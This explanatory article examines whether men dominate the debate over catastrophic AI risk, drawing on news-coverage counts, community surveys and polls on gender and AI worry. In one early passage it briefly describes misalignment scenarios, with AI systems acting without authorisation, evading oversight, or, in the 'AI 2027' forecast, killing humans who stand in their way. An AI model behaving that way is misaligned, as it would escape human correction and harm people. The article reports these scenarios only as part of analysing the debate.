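# Gender and the debate over catastrophic AI risk

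## What is claimed about men and the fear of AI catastrophe?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many of the best-known people who warn of it are men, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Since 2015, some critics have argued that because the people giving these warnings are mostly men, they have made AI look more aggressive and competitive than it need be and have drawn attention away from other problems.

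"AI doom" is the informal name for the view that such a catastrophe is likely. Others call people who hold this view "doomers", sometimes as an insult. Estimates among people given this label vary widely. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the death of everyone on the planet is the most likely outcome. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Egan in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. The blogger Scott Alexander has suggested figures between one in five and one in three, as the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). People therefore often apply the label to those who think humanity will probably survive, and anyone counting doomers has to decide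 how high an estimate must be to qualify.

Catastrophe scenarios also differ in who attacks. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* includes nuclear war and engineered pathogens, and researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, outlined a biological attack still carried out by humans. Other scenarios involve misalignment, in which AI systems act without authorisation or evade oversight, even without malice. In "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an AI covers the prairies with factories and kills the remaining humans with biological weapons because they are in its way. Only some of these scenarios describe a power struggle between people and machines, and the critics who write about men mostly have that kind in mind.

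Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance and sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people). Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a review of the academic literature on AI and existential risk, describe a polarised debate in which sceptics say that the money, regulation and thought devoted to runaway AI would do more good elsewhere. A person can worry about both present harms and runaway AI. Kim (2026), in *AI’s Anti-Woman Problem*, asks policymakers who are starting to take AI safety seriously not to neglect AI's bias against women. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), writing that AI has many real risks and that constant talk of the end of the world has made the situation worse.

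### From a few writers to the news

Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In June 2016 the scholar Kate Crawford wrote in the New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had drawn millions of dollars and many conferences. Governments took up the warnings in 2023, amid the excitement over ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training AI, and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco gathered signatures for a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis and colleagues recount that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning to the EU parliament that September. In November the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic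 harms in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that its work was too dangerous, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Scripps News reported alarm among politicians and major news organisations. Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, while President Trump called the warnings a hoax, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026).

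Critics have linked the fear of AI catastrophe to men since at least 2015. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, wrote that tales of machine takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Crawford wrote in 2016, in a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, while for people who already face bias the threats had arrived. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, in a 2017 essay for Boston Review, sorted futurists into four camps and tied each camp's hopes and fears to the sex, race and wealth of its members. Two essays in the New Statesman, a British magazine, followed the alarm of 2023. Rudra (2023), in *Why are men so scared of robots?*, described men who wanted to play superhero. Kielos-Marçal (2024), *Why men shouldn’t control artificial intelligence*, ran under a standfirst that called the anxiety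 "patriarchy's fear of itself". In August 2025 Hinton, one of the men giving the warning, told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should stop trying to dominate AI and give it "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, linked the proposal to traditional femininity.

### Four claims in one complaint

Writers who make this argument tend to combine several claims. *The Unbearable White Maleness of AI*, a 2023 essay in DAME magazine, argues that AI pundits are mostly privileged white men who treat AI as something to conquer or capitulate to, and who ignore its energy use, its exploitation of poorer countries and the racial and gender bias of the people who build and fund it. The essay presents all this as a single fault, but a reader could accept that the pundits are mostly privileged white men and doubt the rest. The essay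 also attributes the conquer-or-capitulate attitude as much to AI enthusiasts as to people calling for a pause, so that attitude cannot explain why only some of them fear catastrophe.

Taken apart, the complaint contains four claims:

1. Men dominate the debate about catastrophic AI risk.
2. Men frame the danger, more than women do, as a contest for dominance.
3. Audiences see more threat in AI because men deliver the message.
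4. The gender balance of the debate, or of the field behind it, decides which risks get attention.

To test whether men dominate, a researcher needs to compare the share of men among the speakers with the base rate, which is the share of men in the pool the speakers come from. The speakers counted might be signatories of open letters, experts whom journalists quote or writers of popular books, and these groups will give different figures. If 80% of senior AI researchers were men, in a hypothetical case, and a group of them giving the warning was also 80% male, that would reflect the make-up of computer science and reveal nothing specific to AI doom. It also helps to count the doubters, who include men such as Pinker and Marcus, because both sides of the debate may be mostly male.

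To show that men frame AI risk differently from women, researchers need to compare texts by men and women in similar positions writing about the same question. Alarming quotations from famous men are not enough. Ideally, the people rating the language should not know who wrote each text. The language of contest is common in writing about AI. Bareis and colleagues examined 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that many define AI by comparing it with humans as a rival, a habit they trace to Alan Turing's imitation game and to later matches between people and machines. But none of their three research questions concerned the authors' gender, so the review does not establish whether men write this way more than women do or whether everyone in the field picked up the habit from the same source.

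The claim about audiences describes a source effect, in which people respond differently to the same words depending on who delivers them. Testing it calls for an experiment in which researchers give the same warning to two randomly chosen groups. One group would get it under a man's name or in a man's voice, the other under a woman's name or in a woman's voice, and researchers would compare how dangerous each group then thinks AI is. A rise in public fear while men were on television would not be enough evidence, because the technology and the news about it were changing at the same time. Pinker, O'Neil and Rudra do not state this claim outright, but the general complaint that male speakers make AI look aggressive depends on either a source effect or a difference in framing.

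The claim about attention is the hardest to test. It describes an agenda effect, in which who takes part changes which problems get attention. The best evidence would be a conference, funder or newsroom whose gender mix changed for some outside reason and whose choice of topics then changed as well. A correlation alone is weak evidence because it can have more than one explanation. If women in AI study discrimination more often than men do, gender may have drawn them to the topic, or the disciplines that study discrimination may employ more women. Crawford wrote of *affluent white* men, so a study would also have to separate the effect of being a man from the effects of being rich, being white or working for a technology company.

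Any of the four claims can be true while the other three are false. Men could make up nine in ten speakers in a debate where women say the same things in the same words, audiences respond to both alike, and a balanced group would have picked the same risks. In a debate with equal numbers of men and women, men might use words like "takeover" and "control" more often without affecting readers or funders' priorities. With equal numbers and the same wording, there could still be a source effect if listeners found a man's warning more menacing, even if nobody's priorities changed. An agenda effect could occur in a field where women are the majority, if their numbers pushed deepfakes up the list of risks while men and women wrote alike and audiences responded to them alike.

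Real cases also show that one of these claims can hold without the others. Members of the Trump administration keep using the word "dominant" about AI, as Mother Jones describes, while the president dismisses the warnings. They use the language of dominance without predicting catastrophe, and their language is similar to race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that a country or company must win. Marcus is a man who puts present harms first. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof, an objection to the extinction story that would apply equally if women had written it. None of the four claims settles whether AI could kill everyone.

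### Averages and prominent people

Most of the famous people who worry about AI catastrophe are men, but this does not mean that men in general worry about AI more than women do. In the Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 5,000 American adults, women were more likely than men to associate AI with worry and anxiety, and men were more likely to associate it with optimism and excitement. Men can be the majority of those who believe in AI doom even if women are more likely to believe in it. Suppose a field has 800 men and 200 women, and 10% of the men and 20% of the women believe in AI doom. Then 80 men and 40 women believe in it, so two-thirds of the believers are men.

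Selection for prominence can raise the share of men further. The same Shorenstein report found that AI news cited men as experts 4.3 times as often as women (about 81% male) and that headlines named men 14.6 times as often (about 94%). The figures cover AI news of every kind, and the higher share in headlines is probably partly due to headline writers' interest in the heads of companies, but the difference does show how much the share of men depends on the prominence of the people counted.

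It is as risky to judge men in general by the speeches of famous men as it is to infer how famous speakers talk from a survey of the public. Suppose that taste for conflict follows a bell curve, with the same spread for both sexes, and that the average man scores 0.3 standard deviations above the average woman. The standard deviation measures spread, and a gap of 0.3 is small enough that the two curves mostly overlap. About 62% of men would score above the average woman, against 50% of women. But if the population has equal numbers of men and women, men would outnumber women by about 2.6 to 1 among people more than three standard deviations above the average woman. A handful of very combative men at the top of AI is therefore compatible with only a slight average difference between the sexes. It is also compatible with no average difference, if men's scores vary more or if the people who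 fill the top jobs prefer combative men to combative women.

### How researchers assign gender

All these figures depend on someone's decision about who counts as a man or a woman. In a survey, respondents decide for themselves by ticking a box. This is the most direct method, but it can yield too few non-binary respondents for precise estimates. Mother Jones' *Women trust AI less—but no one's asking them* (2026) reports that the Shorenstein researchers centred their analysis on men and women because most respondents identified as one or the other, and that they acknowledged not everyone does. If one respondent in a hundred is non-binary, a survey of 5,000 includes 50 non-binary people, and a percentage from a random sample of 50 has a margin of error of up to about 14 points either way.

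Researchers who count speakers in news archives or names on lists of signatories often infer gender from first names, because they cannot survey everyone. Software checks how many men and women have each name and assigns a gender if the proportion is high enough. But the same name can indicate different genders in different countries. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States. The method also leaves out authors who publish under initials and many people with Chinese names, which lose much of their information about gender when written in the Latin alphabet. Leaving out Chinese names is a particular problem in AI, which has many Chinese researchers. Non-binary people are either classified as men or women or excluded, and a transgender person whose older work carries a former name can be misclassified.

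The other common approach is to go by the pronouns in an article or an official biography. This works for unfamiliar names, and it can identify people who use "they", provided the coder or program doesn't mistake the word for a plural. But it fails for anyone the text mentions only once, by surname, and it repeats any wrong guess the journalist made.

Failures to classify people by gender matter less when the gap is large. If a count found 4.3 men for every woman but failed to classify one person in ten, men would still outnumber women by 2.7 to 1 even if everyone unclassified were a woman. But a modest number of unclassified people, if most were of the same gender, could erase a difference of three or four percentage points.

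## How male is the public debate about AI risk?

The Shorenstein Center at Harvard examined more than 78,000 American news articles about AI and found that men received about 81% of the expert citations and 94% of the headline mentions. The articles ran from July 2025 to June 2026 and cited well over 100,000 experts, according to Mother Jones. Because they cover all AI news, someone explaining how chatbots affect office work counts as much as someone predicting extinction.

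The total of 100,000 probably counts people again each time an article cites them. If so, a few famous men could account for much of the gap. For example, if journalists quoted 70 men and 30 women once each, and one male chief executive 60 times, men would make up 70% of the people quoted but 81% of the quotations.

Luba Kassova, co-founder of the consultancy AKAS, found a similar balance for 2023. In *Where Are All the 'Godmothers' of AI?* (The Guardian, November 2023), she reported a pronoun-based count of men and women in a large database of online news. News about AI in English-speaking countries had quoted men 3.7 times as often as women, so about 79% of the quotations were from men. The two counts used different articles and methods, so the two-point difference doesn't show that coverage became more male.

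In *Four biases that leave under-represented groups out of GenAI-assisted journalism*, Kassova also compared five men with the 42 women on Time magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The men were Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. English-language media quoted the five men eight times as often as all 42 women combined, so the average man in the group was quoted about 67 times as often as the average woman on the list. This exaggerates the gap between ordinary male and female experts because it compares a few celebrities with a long list of women. It would be fairer to compare the five most quoted men with the five most quoted women. Kassova's figures do show that a few men receive a very large share of the attention, though only some of them are known for warning about AI.

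### AI compared with other news

Men dominate expert commentary on most subjects. Every five years, volunteers for the Global Media Monitoring Project record who appears in the news on a single day. On 6 May 2025 they coded 30,049 articles in 94 countries. *Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) reports that men were 77% of the experts in newspapers, radio and television, and 72% of those on news websites. Men were also 78% of the scientists, engineers and technology professionals in print and broadcast news. The AI figures of 79% and 81% are a little above the average for experts and very close to that for people in technical jobs.

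Older counts also found that most quoted experts were men. Researchers at King's College London found that men made up four in five experts quoted in online news articles, according to the World Economic Forum's *Research shows four in five experts cited in online news are men* (2018). *Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting* (2023) reports three men for every woman among experts quoted on the pandemic, with a larger gap in conservative outlets than in liberal ones. The share of men is about 75% in pandemic coverage and about 80% in AI coverage, so most of the imbalance existed before AI became a big story.

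American coverage of AI may still be unusually male by American standards. On the monitoring day, women were 40% of the people in North American newspapers, radio and television, compared with 26% worldwide. In the Shorenstein data, women received 19% of expert citations. The 19% and 40% are not directly comparable, because the 40% includes eyewitnesses and members of the public, roles in which women appear more often than they do as experts.

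The share of men can also fall quickly. The ANU Fenner School's *New research shows men still outnumber women as experts in science news* (2026) reports that women were 45% of the people quoted in Australian science news from 2018 to 2022, up from 20% in earlier studies. Worldwide, women's share of experts on news websites rose more slowly, from 21% in 2015 to 28% in 2025.

### Stories about AI's dangers

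The counts of AI news described so far do not separate stories about danger from stories about products, share prices or schools. A Spanish study comes closer. *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?* ("Who can speak about artificial intelligence?"; Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández, 2026) examined 311 articles published between January and June 2025 on the websites of two national newspapers, El País and El Mundo. Every article had "artificial intelligence" or its Spanish abbreviation in the headline. Of the 529 people the articles used as sources, 387 (73%) were men and 142 were women.

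They then sorted the articles by their main framing. About 30% focused on AI's threats and risks. Women were 29.6% of the sources in these articles, slightly more than their 26.8% share overall, which suggests that journalists did not turn especially to men when the subject was danger. Women's share was lowest, at 20.2%, in articles about AI as a contest between states.

The difference of three points is too small to show that they had more. If the threat articles contained 30% of the sources, or about 157 people, a percentage from a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of seven points either way. The category also covered any article centred on potential negative effects, so stories about deepfakes and extinction would both have qualified. If women were 45% of the sources on discrimination and 15% of those on extinction, and each subject had the same number of sources,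 the combined figure would be 30%, and readers could not tell from it how male the extinction stories were.

In the Spanish articles, women were 19% of the sources in those strictly about technology, 37% in those about health and 40% in those about education. The share in coverage of catastrophic risk could be near either end of that range, depending on how editors treat the subject. They will probably call computer scientists if they treat it as a question about how the systems work, but have a wider choice of sources if they treat it as a question for governments.

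The women in these articles were slightly more likely than the men to appear as experts, but there were so few women that men still made up about seven in ten of the experts. Seven of the 23 people who received a full interview were women.

The gender of the journalists may explain a little of this. Men alone signed 59% of the Spanish articles and women alone signed 15%. Macharia and colleagues found that on news websites, women's share of the people in a story was nine percentage points higher when the reporter was a woman. If that gap held at the two Spanish newspapers and women had signed as many articles as men, women's share of the sources would have risen by only two or three percentage points, and most sources would still have been men.

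### Communities and open letters

Surveys are another way to measure the debate, besides journalists' choices. Much of the early writing about AI catastrophe came from two overlapping communities that survey their own members. One is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Its donors have funded a good deal of AI safety research. The other is the rationalists, who are interested in clear reasoning and the future of AI, and who gather around the online forum LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten.

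Effective altruists are mostly men. In the movement's 2024 survey of 2,078 people, 68.8% of those who gave their gender were men and 26.3% were women. The rest were non-binary or described themselves in another way. The share of men was 75.9% in 2014 and 66.2% in 2022. People who joined recently were more likely to be women than people who joined early, which could mean that the movement now recruits more women or that women leave sooner. The survey's organisers caution that nobody knows the make-up of the whole movement, so they cannot tell how well the respondents represent it.

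The rationalists are much more male. LessWrong's 2011 survey had 1,090 respondents, of whom 89% were male and 8.4% female. In the forum's *2022 Survey Results*, 21 women made up 11.5% of those who answered the question. That implies a sample of only about 180 people, with a margin of error of nearly five points, so it is weak evidence of any change since 2011. Alexander's survey of his readers is much larger. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents in early 2025, and *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* puts them at 87.8% male and 12.1% female. Its writer relied largely on AI-written code and told readers to be suspicious of the results, but the figures are close to those from both LessWrong surveys.

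Women are therefore about one in four effective altruists and one in eight rationalists, so a critic's estimate of how male "the AI risk community" is can vary widely depending on whom they count. Neither group is a sample of people who believe in AI doom. Some effective altruists donate only to malaria prevention, and plenty of people read Alexander for his essays on psychiatry. Most members of both groups never speak about AI in public.

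Open letters show more directly who has given a warning. The two obvious ones to examine are the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction from 2023 and the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Nobody seems to have published a count of either list by gender. Prominent women signed both. The first was signed by the computer scientist Dawn Song and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and the second by Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser.

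The result of such a count depends on whom it includes. The organisers of these letters list famous names first, so the first hundred signatories may have a different gender balance from the whole list. Politicians, clergy and entertainers also signed the second statement, so comparing all its signatories with AI researchers would make little sense. It would be better to count only the signatories who work on AI, classify them by gender where public biographies make it clear, and report how many remain unclassified.

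### Are the warners more male than the field?

The base rate for this comparison depends on which part of the AI field the speakers come from. One estimate comes from a November 2023 letter in which 702 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees demanded that the board reinstate Altman as chief executive. Kassova found that more than 75% of the signatories were men, an imbalance that she said matched the one the consultancy McKinsey reported for AI teams in 2022. Even if everyone who did not sign was a woman, men would still have been at least 70% of OpenAI's staff.

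The share of men was far higher among leading AI academics. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* used Google Scholar to list the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. Only 18 of the 300, or 6%, were women. The list is from 2019 and covers only people who had Google Scholar profiles and academic email addresses, so the current figure may be different. But researchers who were already famous in 2019, such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, came from a generation in which nearly all the leading researchers were men.

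| Group | Period | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism survey respondents | 2024 | 69% |
| Sources in Spanish articles on AI's threats (Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández) | 2025 | 70% |
| OpenAI employees who signed the Altman letter (The Guardian) | 2023 | over 75% |
| Experts in print and broadcast news on all subjects (Macharia and colleagues) | 2025 | 77% |
| Experts in American news about AI (Shorenstein Center) | 2025–26 | 81% |
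| Astral Codex Ten survey respondents (*The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*) | 2025 | 88% |
| Most cited AI academics in Britain and the US (Reuters Institute) | 2019 | 94% |

Effective altruists appear to be slightly less male than the staff of a leading AI company, and rationalists considerably more male. Both groups are less male than the 300 academics. These numbers don't support the claim that people who worry about AI catastrophe are in general more male than people who work on AI, though rationalists do appear to be more male than the AI workforce as a whole.

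The choice of base rate matters even more for short lists of famous people. If a newspaper chose ten people who warn of catastrophe at random from a pool that is 94% male, all ten would be men about 54% of the time. If the pool were 75% male, this would happen less than 6% of the time. An all-male list of eminent professors is therefore unremarkable, but an all-male list of people who work on AI would need another explanation, such as the rarity of women in senior posts or the journalist's habits. Neither base rate suits Nick Bostrom, who is a philosopher, or Musk, who is an entrepreneur.

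### Does coverage add to the imbalance?

Journalists could be reflecting a male field or making it look more male than it is. The Reuters Institute's researchers could test this because they measured the field and its coverage in the same sample. They searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets for mentions of the 300 academics since 1980. Overall, women were mentioned roughly in proportion to their numbers, making up 6% of the sample and receiving 6.7% of the mentions. But they were over-represented in the United States, where eight women (5% of the American sample) received 11.4% of the mentions, and under-represented in Britain, where ten women (7% of the British sample) received 1.4%.

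With so few women in each country, one person can change the result. Coverage was also very uneven, with ten academics in each country getting at least 70% of the mentions and more than half of all the academics getting none. In the researchers' statistical model, being a woman was associated with about four times as many mentions in the United States, though they acknowledged that the model was very uncertain. At most, these data show that journalists were not consistently ignoring the few women at the top of the field.

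In science more broadly, journalists seem to under-quote women. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that the media cite women less often than men, even relative to their share of scientists. The same happens in law. Macharia and colleagues found that women were 25% of the legal professionals in print and broadcast news, while the International Bar Association found in a survey of 11 countries that women were 47% of lawyers. The news sample covered many more countries, but that probably does not account for the 22-point difference.

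The same calculation can be done roughly for AI. If men were 75% of the people journalists could have quoted and 81% of the experts they did quote, the average woman in the pool was quoted about 70% as often as the average man. This gap may overstate how much journalists favor men. Reporters tend to call professors and heads of companies, and if men hold a larger share of those jobs than of AI jobs in general, a reporter with no preference between men and women would still quote a disproportionate number of men. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the 75% is for one company in 2023 and the 81% is for a whole country's news in 2025.

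### Prominent women and their coverage

Several women have been central to work on catastrophic AI risk. Beth Barnes founded METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI models can carry out long and potentially dangerous tasks without help. At the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace led a series of surveys, one of which asked 2,778 AI researchers about the technology's future, including the chance that it causes human extinction. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra wrote an influential forecast of when AI might transform the world economy. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns and protests to halt development of the most powerful systems. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

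The debate relies on these women's work more than a list of its best-known participants would suggest. When a commentator quotes AI researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction, the numbers often come from Grace's surveys, but a count of speakers would include the commentator and might omit Grace.

Toner's case also shows how quickly the people at the top can change. She and Tasha McCauley were two of the four directors who dismissed Altman, and both lost their seats when he returned a few days later. Kassova noted that the new board was all white men and asked what would happen to the concerns the two women had raised. In a global AKAS count that year, articles about AI mentioned Altman twice as often as the 42 women on Time's list combined. The Conversation's *The AI industry is on the verge of becoming another boys' club* pointed out that a New York Times list of the people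 behind the modern AI movement, published around the same time, named no women.

It is harder to say whether any of these women gets less coverage than her standing deserves, because standing has little to do with coverage for men either. In the Reuters Institute's sample, a researcher's citation count did not predict how often the news mentioned them, but ties to industry did. The 16% of academics with such ties received 65% of the mentions, perhaps because technology companies have large publicity departments, or because they hire academics who are already well known. Barnes, Grace and Elmore made their names at non-profits, so if journalists call them less often than they call Altman, their employers may be part of the reason. It would be more useful to compare Barnes with men who run non-profits of a similar size, such as Nate Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

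When attention surged in September 2026, most of the prominent people in the coverage were again men: Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Dario Amodei, Musk and Altman. Scripps News quoted Heidy Khlaaf, who was criticising the extinction story. These six people, five of whom had senior or technical jobs at AI companies, are too few to tell us much about the hundreds of others reporters must have called in September and October. The Shorenstein data end in June 2026, so they cannot show whether the alarm brought more women into the news or gave the same few men more space.

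## Are men or women more worried about AI?

In most surveys of the general public, women are somewhat more worried about AI than men, even though most of the people famous for warning about it are men. Most of these surveys measure worry about AI in general, so someone who reports being worried may be thinking of lost jobs or fake videos and have no fear of extinction.

### General worry

*The gender gap in AI* (2026), by the polling organisation Pew Research Center, gives detailed figures for the United States. In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have on society and on them personally over the next 20 years, and how fast AI was advancing.

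| Answer | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative effect on society | 43% | 36% |
| AI will have a positive effect on society | 11% | 22% |
| AI will have a negative effect on me | 33% | 27% |
| AI will have a positive effect on me | 17% | 29% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 58% |

Men were also pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but they were almost evenly split about its effect on their own lives. Women were about twice as likely to expect personal harm as benefit. Men and women differed more on whether AI would help society than on whether it would harm it. Women were seven points more likely than men to expect harm, but only half as likely to expect good. More than half of the women did not predict a negative effect on society, and most of these either expected equal amounts of good and bad or weren't sure.

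Familiarity may explain part of the difference. Men were more likely than women to have heard a lot about AI (55% against 41%) and to use chatbots every day (27% against 20%). In *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, women likewise reported more anxiety about AI and less knowledge of it. Regular use may lead people to see more benefits, though those who already expect benefits are also more likely to become regular users. A complete lack of contact with AI can't explain the difference, because almost as many women (47%) as men (50%) in Pew's survey had used a chatbot.

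Surveys in other countries and years found a similar pattern. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the UK in April, and 44% of the women disagreed that AI is positive for humanity, while 18% agreed. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that men saw less risk than women in AI in general and in two of its uses, medical diagnosis and driverless cars. That study predates ChatGPT, so the gap did not begin with the recent alarm. The University of Oxford describes a survey of ten advanced economies that also found a gender gap in attitudes to automation and AI at work.

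### Risk aversion and exposure to job loss

In a January 2026 paper in PNAS Nexus, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues tried to explain the gap. They surveyed 3,049 people in the United States and Canada, according to Hedrih's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (2026). They collected the answers in November 2023 through a YouGov panel that people choose to join, according to Caltech, where one of the researchers works.

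Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) describes women as about 11% more likely to think the risks outweigh the benefits, but it was their average score that was 11% higher. Both averages were below 5, the middle of the scale, so even women leaned slightly towards disagreeing on average.

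The researchers proposed two explanations. One was risk aversion, a preference for a sure thing over a gamble that pays the same on average. When asked to choose between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000, women chose the certain money more often than men. The other was exposure, or how much a person stands to lose if AI changes the workplace. Women do more of the clerical, administrative and service work that AI may disrupt. The researchers used education as a rough measure of exposure, assuming that graduates can adapt more easily, and also checked job-specific measures.

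Among people who chose the gamble, men and women rated AI about equally risky, but among those who chose the certain money, women rated it riskier. Graduates of both sexes saw less risk than non-graduates. But ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* reports that women gave higher risk ratings than men at each level of education, so differences in education cannot explain the whole gap.

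Hedrih and Caltech both say that risk aversion and exposure help drive the gap, but neither gives the percentage that the two factors explain. Risk aversion, at least as this one question measures it, may explain less than the word "driver" suggests. If, for example, 80% of women and 70% of men chose the certain money, and people who chose it rated AI half a point riskier than people who gambled, the ten-point difference in choices would account for 0.05 of the 0.49-point gap, or about a tenth. Most of the gap would be between women and men who gave the same answer about the money. Perhaps the women who chose the certain $1,000 were more risk-averse than the men who did, which a single yes-or-no question cannot detect, or perhaps something else makes cautious women more wary of AI than cautious men.

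The team's experiment is better evidence that uncertainty matters, because the researchers controlled how uncertain the benefits were. Participants read about a company considering generative AI and were given different odds that the technology would create more jobs than it destroyed. When the chance was 30%, women's support for adopting AI averaged 2.63 on a five-point scale and men's 2.98. When a net gain in jobs was certain, the gap disappeared. Less certain benefits therefore reduced women's support more than men's. Magistro told Northeastern Global News that she thinks exclusion and socialisation are part of the reason, since boys receive more encouragement towards mathematics and science.

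However, the experiment was about jobs. People who dislike uncertainty about employment might also dislike uncertainty about survival, in which case women should be more alarmed than men by a 10% chance of extinction. But the worst result in the $1,000 question was to leave with nothing. People who refuse that gamble might react differently to a small chance of a disaster that would kill everyone, including those who had no say in building AI.

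Evidence on the fear of job loss is also mixed. If women's greater exposure made them more worried, they would probably be more afraid of losing work to AI. In Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53% of Americans feared that AI would put them or someone in their household out of work, and men and women were about equally likely to fear this. But the wording may hide a difference, because a husband and wife who answer for their household are thinking about the same two jobs and could give the same answer even if only the wife's job were at risk.

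### Which risks worry women more?

A British study makes it possible to compare particular worries. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) analysed a government survey of attitudes to data and AI to find out why men use generative AI more often than women. Their most striking figures therefore measure use rather than worry. Among people who named mental health as a risk of AI in 2024, 33.4% of the men and 13.9% of the women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. Everyone in that comparison had the worry, so the 19.5-point difference does not show that women worried more.

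The same table gives the number of people who named each risk and the percentage of them who were women. The 2024 sample had 4,927 men and women, of whom 51.7% were women, so one can calculate the share of each sex that named each risk.

| Risk of AI | Share of women who named it | Share of men who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion of creativity | 33.7% | 26.8% |
| Job displacement | 39.5% | 36.0% |
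| Terrorism | 21.0% | 18.1% |
| Mental health | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Loss of human agency | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Disinformation | 27.7% | 29.2% |
| Data privacy | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| Bias | 12.1% | 15.4% |

Whether men or women are more worried depends on the risk. Women were more likely to name terrorism and mental health, while men were slightly more likely to name loss of human agency. The difference on human agency is small enough to be chance, but the three-point gap on terrorism and the seven-point gap on creativity probably aren't. Men were also more likely to name bias, although women are among the people it harms.

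Terrorism and loss of human agency are the closest items in the table to catastrophic AI risk, but neither is very close. A terrorist attack using AI could kill ten people or ten million. "Loss of human agency" could mean machines seizing power or people letting an app choose their route home or their next job. Also, women were 70% of the respondents aged 18 to 24, so a worry that is common among young people would seem more typical of women than it is.

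### Who expects a catastrophe?

General worry about AI is a poor guide to belief in catastrophe because AI means different things to different people. When Pew asked Americans what technology they first associated with AI, about three in ten named chatbots and only about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In a YouGov survey, 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. If women are more likely than men to say that AI will be bad for society, most of the difference could therefore come from concerns unrelated to extinction.

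People can also think a catastrophe is likely without worrying much about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June. About 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two. If men and women differ in how readily they express worry, a question about feelings could produce a gender gap even if both thought extinction equally likely.

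Few polls about extinction seem to report men's and women's answers separately. The nearest measure is in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a study of 1,151 people that included a scale for fear of a "cybernetic revolt", in which machines turn against humans. Women averaged 3.10 and men 2.95, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would be more afraid than a randomly chosen man about 53% of the time.

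Even that small difference may be due to chance. The study compared men and women on nine kinds of anxiety. If the sexes did not differ on any of them, nine independent tests would still produce at least one apparently significant difference about 37% of the time. The result for the revolt scale only just passed the usual threshold for significance. The study is weak evidence that women fear a takeover slightly more than men do, and it does not support the idea that men in general fear it more. Men scored higher on anxiety about being replaced at work and about interacting with AI. Fearing a takeover is also different from expecting one, since a person may dread a machine revolt but think it has one chance in a thousand.

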